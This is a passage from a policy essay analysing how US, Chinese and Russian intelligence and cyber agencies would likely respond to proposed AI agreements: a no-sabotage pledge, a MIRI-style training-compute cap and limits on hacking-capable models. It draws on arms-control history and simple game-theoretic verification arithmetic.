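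The US-China AI talks lapsed when Trump returned to office. By April 2025 his administration had not said whether it would continue them, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* attributes the lapse to staffing, since the generalists who ran the Geneva channel had neither technical knowledge of advanced models nor authority over them.

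At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. He was already running the trade negotiations from which the AI talks grew. On 20 September, Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, according to China Daily's *China, US delegations hold trade talks in New York* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

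Later that week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to start an AI dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November the governments still had not said who would staff it. The staffing could matter a lot to the agencies. If a Chinese data centre failed and Beijing asked whether Americans had caused it, only a few people at the NSA, Cyber Command or the CIA might know.

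After Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). An agency could keep that promise by having an officer approve a sabotage campaign that AI agents then carried out. The American agencies would be giving up something they say they don't do, as with the 2015 understanding on commercial theft.

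The other reported subjects would also leave most of the agencies' work unaffected. The United States wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The newsletter aisafetychina quotes Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". In November he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of this would stop either government from hacking the other's laboratories. A training cap seems even further off, since EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump said in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

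Press accounts of the New York meeting name the heads of the delegations but do not establish whether intelligence officials attended or wrote any of the briefing papers. Asia Society expects the NSA to insist on a major role in evaluating advanced models at home, but does not consider it an obvious participant in the early talks. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that China's MSS has a role in testing related to software flaws, but none of the counterparts he suggests for American negotiators is an intelligence service. If the agencies affect these talks, they will probably do so through advice and objections inside their own governments, as they did with the UN texts.

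### Spying and sabotage in a draft treaty

MIRI, the research institute that published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, has also drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under its severe version of the training cap, states would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total and monitor those above 10²². Owners of more than a handful of advanced chips would have to move them to monitored sites.

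The treaty would give intelligence agencies a formal role. Its technical body would collect information that member states had gathered on their own, and could use it to justify inspecting a suspicious site. If a state seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, others could take "protective actions", including cyber operations to sabotage the project. They would normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. A state that acted would have to explain publicly what it had targeted and when it would stop.

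An agency that wanted to keep a sabotage mission could be better off under this treaty than under a no-sabotage pledge, because the treaty would make some of its operations lawful. It would probably object to the public explanation, since agencies such as Britain's National Cyber Force normally refuse to acknowledge their operations.

Older arms control treaties also protected intelligence collection. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification, which included satellites, and not to hide things in ways that would defeat them. This gave some legal protection to spy satellites, which each side had once treated as hostile. But the treaty protected only collection consistent with international law, so negotiators who wanted to extend that protection to hacking would first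 have to get the two sides to agree on whether hacking is lawful.

### A pledge not to sabotage AI facilities

India and Pakistan have an agreement much like this for nuclear sites. In 1988 they promised not to take part in any action aimed at damaging each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, even though they have fought in that time and their intelligence services remain bitter rivals.

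Lists of protected facilities would be harder to write for AI. Private companies own most of the facilities, and some rent computing power abroad. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department was tightening restrictions on overseas data centres that Chinese companies use. If a Chinese laboratory trained a model in a rented Malaysian data centre, the pledge would have to specify whether the building, the laboratory's software or neither counted as a Chinese facility. Each government would also have to either reveal a secret site by listing it or leave it unprotected.

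A SIGINT agency would gain from receiving such a list, since it would learn what its rival admitted to owning and could look for what was missing. It would also worry less about its own country's cyber command ruining its access. It would want the pledge to permit espionage explicitly, as it would with a ban on sabotaging power grids, in case a rival found one of its footholds. With that exemption, an agency such as the NSA would probably support the pledge, or at least not oppose it.

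A cyber command would lose more and gain little. It would give up a mission it might otherwise receive, and it would worry about being barred in wartime from attacking a data centre that runs an enemy's military AI, which could be a lawful target. Its lawyers would probably ask for the pledge to lapse in wartime and for an exception if a rival lost control of an AI system. Both requests are reasonable, but the second could defeat the purpose of the pledge. A government would have the strongest motive for sabotage when it believed a rival's project was about to escape control, which is the situation advocates of MAIM most fear, and the exception would give it a legal excuse.

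If the command got these exceptions, it would have a reason to keep its access to foreign AI facilities in case it needed to use the exceptions. Meanwhile, it could describe the access as intelligence collection. The command therefore seems more likely to keep its access quietly than to campaign publicly against the pledge.

### A cap on the largest training runs

How much intelligence work a cap requires depends on how low it is. An Nvidia H100, an advanced AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A developer who wants to finish a run in 100 days, or about 8.6 million seconds, needs roughly

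number of chips = operations in the run ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.6 × 10⁶)

Each chip draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included.

| Size of run | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations (MIRI's ban) | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

Satellites can find a site that draws 400 megawatts, because it needs large buildings, substations and a lot of cooling. A few hundred chips would fit inside an ordinary commercial building, and with newer chips the numbers would be even smaller. A government checking MIRI's low limit would therefore depend much more on intercepted messages, informants, chip sales records and inspectors than a government checking a limit near the top of the table.

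A SIGINT agency would benefit from this, because it would gain a lasting monitoring task and the cap would not stop it from spying on anyone. Its main worry would be its own classified computing centres. Even if the NSA truthfully said that a centre's chips were for breaking codes, Chinese inspectors would want to confirm that nobody was training a model there. The NSA would probably demand that classified sites be exempt. China would then demand the same for the MSS and the military, and either country could hide a training run at an exempt site.

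Inspections can be designed to expose fewer secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a surprise inspection may cover sensitive equipment and switch off computer displays. Inspectors of a classified data centre might count the chips and measure the power and the connections between machines without seeing any data. Such limits would probably not satisfy an agency that fears inspectors may be spies.

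A cyber command would have less at stake in an AI agreement than in limits on its own operations. It would lose access to better future models, and an effective cap on AI training would remove much of the reason to sabotage foreign projects. Under a treaty like MIRI's, it would gain the job of punishing violators. It would most likely follow the Pentagon's overall view and ask for an exemption for military training runs. If such a cap fails in Washington, opposition from AI companies and the White House will probably have mattered more than the command's.

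### Limits on models with strong hacking ability

Both kinds of agency would find it hardest to accept a limit on hacking models that applied to governments. A strict limit would take away AI tools that both already have or are building, whereas the other two agreements mostly concern future projects.

The agencies would find a limit quite attractive if it applied only to everyone else. If criminals and foreign hackers could not use the best models, the agencies would have fewer attacks to handle. Fewer people would also discover the zero-days the NSA was keeping for operations, so its stockpile would last longer. Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors suggests a limit of this kind.

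The NSA would also strongly influence how the US government defined a dangerous model. According to Asia Society, an executive order of June 2026 created a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability, which security agencies run in coordination with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing institute. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it. The benchmark is secret partly because publishing the threshold could reveal what American operators can do. Administration officials also reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its own evaluations for the time being. To agree on a threshold with China, negotiators would need the NSA's help and probably its permission to disclose the test.

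The NSA is a reasonable choice for this role because few other bodies understand hacking as well. But it would have the same conflict of interest as in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where it runs the secretariat while having its own operations to protect. The NSA could set the threshold high enough to leave its own tools unregulated, and outsiders would not be able to tell.

Compliance would be harder to check than with a training cap, because an agency can copy a finished model's files onto a classified network and run the model without a new data centre. Inspectors would face much the same problem as with malware. Companies also need strong models to find and repair flaws in their own software, so a ban on the ability itself would hurt defenders too. Asia Society considers cyber operations especially sensitive for the two governments. It suggests that biological, radiological and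 nuclear risks may be easier to start with, because neither government wants that knowledge to reach third parties.

I expect both agencies would support limits on private users, demand an exemption for themselves, and argue openly within their own government against any agreement that lacked one.

 Outside the United States, quiet non-compliance is more likely, since a service that faces little legal review can simply keep the model.

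### Predicted reactions

The table's predictions for agencies like the NSA and Cyber Command are inferences from past behaviour, and no official has confirmed any of them.

| Agreement | Agency | Would lose | Would gain | Main influence | Most likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) No-sabotage pledge | SIGINT agency | Footholds that a rival may mistake for sabotage | A list of the rival's sites; less disruption of its access | Advice on whether foreign sabotage is detectable | Support, with an exemption for spying |
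| (A) No-sabotage pledge | Cyber command | A possible mission and some wartime targets | Little | War plans and military lawyers | Demands for exemptions, while quietly keeping access |
| (B) Training cap | SIGINT agency | Some secrecy at its own computing sites | Long-term monitoring work | Estimates of the rival's compliance | Support, with an exemption for classified sites |
| (B) Training cap | Cyber command | Better future models | Enforcement work, if the treaty permits sabotage | The Pentagon's position | Demands for a military exemption |
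| (C) Hacking-model limit | SIGINT agency | A fast way to find flaws | Longer-lasting zero-days, if others must comply | Classified tests of models | Support for limits on others, opposition to limits on itself |
| (C) Hacking-model limit | Cyber command | Speed and scale in operations | Fewer capable attackers | Testimony to Congress and claims of military need | Open opposition unless exempt |

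Russian and Chinese services are harder to predict. Their record suggests that they would let diplomats sign the no-sabotage pledge or the hacking-model limit and then ignore parts of it. A training cap would be harder to ignore because foreign inspectors would enter their countries. Russia's refusal to join the Budapest Convention suggests that the FSB would openly object to such inspections.

### The case for expecting resistance

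A sabotage mission would bring an agency money, staff and authority, and an agreement could take them away. The American nuclear weapons laboratories offer a precedent. In 1978 President Carter wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests. The laboratory directors, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, told him that keeping the weapons reliable required testing. Carter retreated from a permanent ban, and Agnew later said that he and Batzel had changed Carter's mind.

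Cyber Command is in a different position. Commanders already ask it for more operations than it can carry out, so it would still have plenty of work if it lost this mission. Governments can also compensate an institution for what it loses. When President Clinton backed a complete nuclear test ban in 1995, the laboratories went along with it, and the government promised them an expensive programme for maintaining the weapons without explosions. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Agencies will have a stronger financial reason to resist an AI agreement if a government creates units and budgets for sabotaging AI projects, so an agreement would probably meet less resistance before that happens.

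Agencies may also resist an agreement because they want to keep their access to a rival's laboratories. Operators may need months or years to get into a well-defended laboratory, and if they gave up that access and the agreement collapsed, they might have to spend that time again. A commander could reasonably tell the president that giving up access is harder to reverse than giving up a missile, which can be stored. But access decays anyway, so the state would have to keep rebuilding it even without an agreement. A pledge that permits espionage would answer the commander's objection by preserving much of the access, though the rival would have to trust the intruders only to watch.

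The agency's control of secret evidence is probably its greatest advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject a common view of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, but the scores they use to describe it can illustrate how much depends on detection. A state scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They warn that only the order of the scores matters.

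Suppose two states have signed a training cap, and one of them considers a secret run. The other will discover it with probability *d* and start racing again. The cheater can expect 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 4 − 2*d*, compared with 3 for complying, so cheating is worse than complying when *d* is above one half. If the NSA put the chance of discovering a secret Chinese run at 60 percent, the cap would look sound, but at 40 percent China would seem to have a reason to cheat. Few people outside the agency could tell which estimate was better.

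Something similar happened in 1979, when the United States lost listening posts in Iran that had monitored Soviet missile tests. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, reportedly told senators that fully replacing the lost capability would take until 1984. The defense secretary, Harold Brown, said that in about a year the country could recover enough of it to check compliance with the proposed SALT II missile treaty. Both may have been right, since checking a treaty does not require everything an intelligence agency would like to know. Senators at least heard estimates from two officials with different responsibilities.

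Outsiders could make their own estimates for a training cap. Private researchers already study large data centres using commercial satellite images and building permits, and chip makers know roughly how many chips they have sold. These sources would help much less with a low limit like MIRI's, and hardly at all with a no-sabotage pledge or a limit on hacking models.

Agencies also fear that inspections will expose their methods. If American officials asked to inspect a particular warehouse in Chengdu, Chinese officials would wonder how the Americans knew about it. The Chinese might search the owner's phones and email, find the NSA's software and cut off several other sources. The NSA might prefer to let a violation continue so that it could keep watching, much as it might resist an attack that would end its access.

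Governments have often accepted this risk. In 1993 American officials showed satellite photographs of a suspected North Korean nuclear waste site to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which then pressed for a special inspection. Officials can also wait until they can plausibly attribute their suspicion to a second source, such as an electricity record. The problem is more serious when all the evidence comes from one hacked account, and an agency might reasonably refuse to release it.

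### The case against expecting resistance

A verified agreement needs people to monitor compliance, and SIGINT agencies have benefited from this role before. Soviet missiles broadcast measurements during test flights, which American listening posts intercepted. The SALT II treaty of 1979 forbade both sides from encrypting this data if doing so would prevent the other from checking compliance. It never formally entered into force, but the START treaty of 1991 went further and generally required each side to broadcast the data without encryption and hand over recordings, so the Americans could collect better intelligence with the treaty than without it.

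An AI treaty could have comparable clauses, which might require laboratories to report large training runs and keep records that inspectors could compare with intercepted messages. Talks can help even without an agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, according to former officials, the dialogue offers Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

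A signals intelligence agency may prefer a training cap to a no-sabotage pledge. Governments would depend on the agency's reports for as long as a treaty capping training lasted, whereas a pledge would give it little new work and make foreign governments more suspicious of its footholds.

But the same advantage could make the cap harder to negotiate, because a rival has more reason to refuse inspections if a SIGINT agency expects to gain more from them. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications. Chinese officials know this history and would suspect that inspectors at their data centres were also working for the NSA.

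The threat of sabotage might also help enforce a cap. In the example of the secret training run, suppose the state that discovers the run also sabotages the project and races ahead. The cheater now scores 0 if caught, and can expect 4(1 − *d*). Cheating stops being worthwhile once *d* is above one quarter, instead of one half. If the sabotage worked only half the time, the threshold would be one third. A cyber command could therefore support a treaty that let it keep its mission but directed that mission at violators.

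MIRI's draft treaty follows this approach, but the arithmetic leaves out false alarms. An agency might mistake a permitted run for a violation and persuade its government to sabotage the run, and the victim could conclude that the treaty offered no protection. A broad no-sabotage pledge would prevent such attacks, but it would also remove the enforcement that lowers the threshold. Negotiators who wanted both protection and enforcement would have to let states sabotage only proven violators, and decide who judges the proof.

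Another reason for doubt is that negotiators would now be starting from informal competition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open question how states could move from threatening sabotage to a verified agreement, and suggests that credible promises of non-aggression might help. If so, a command's continued preparations could make a cap harder to reach, even if they would help to enforce it afterwards.

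### Data centres, companies and leaders

The strongest objection to cyber treaties was that nobody can count malware. A cap on AI training largely avoids this problem, at least when the limit is high, because large training runs need chips and electricity that other people can see. An official who opposed the cap would have to show that a particular violation could go undetected, and the defence secretary or an outside expert could check some of the reasoning. Violations may become harder to detect as developers find ways to train strong models with less computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues list adapting verification to changes in AI among the problems that have no final solution.

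Because AI companies are privately owned, their interests would also affect the politics of an agreement. A company that suspects sabotage can have its own engineers investigate, and may tell the public or demand that its government respond. American AI companies would have a reason to support a no-sabotage pledge, because it would protect their data centres. They would have more reason to oppose a training cap, which would limit their main business, or inspectors who might see their methods. A company that sells to the NSA could share the agency's wish for an exemption from limits on hacking models. If the United States later rejected an AI limit, people could easily blame the agencies for a decision that companies had influenced more.

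Leaders may also pay closer attention to an AI agreement than they did to cyber norms, which diplomats mostly negotiated without them. Trump and Xi have discussed AI in person at three summits this year and plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A president who thinks an uncontrolled AI system could endanger his country can overrule a cyber command, much as a defense secretary was apparently able to order a pause in operations against Russia.

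Higher stakes can also make a leader unwilling to give up any weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. AsiaOne reports that Bessent praised the Shenzhen agreement but said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that holds this view could reject a training cap even if no agency asked it to.
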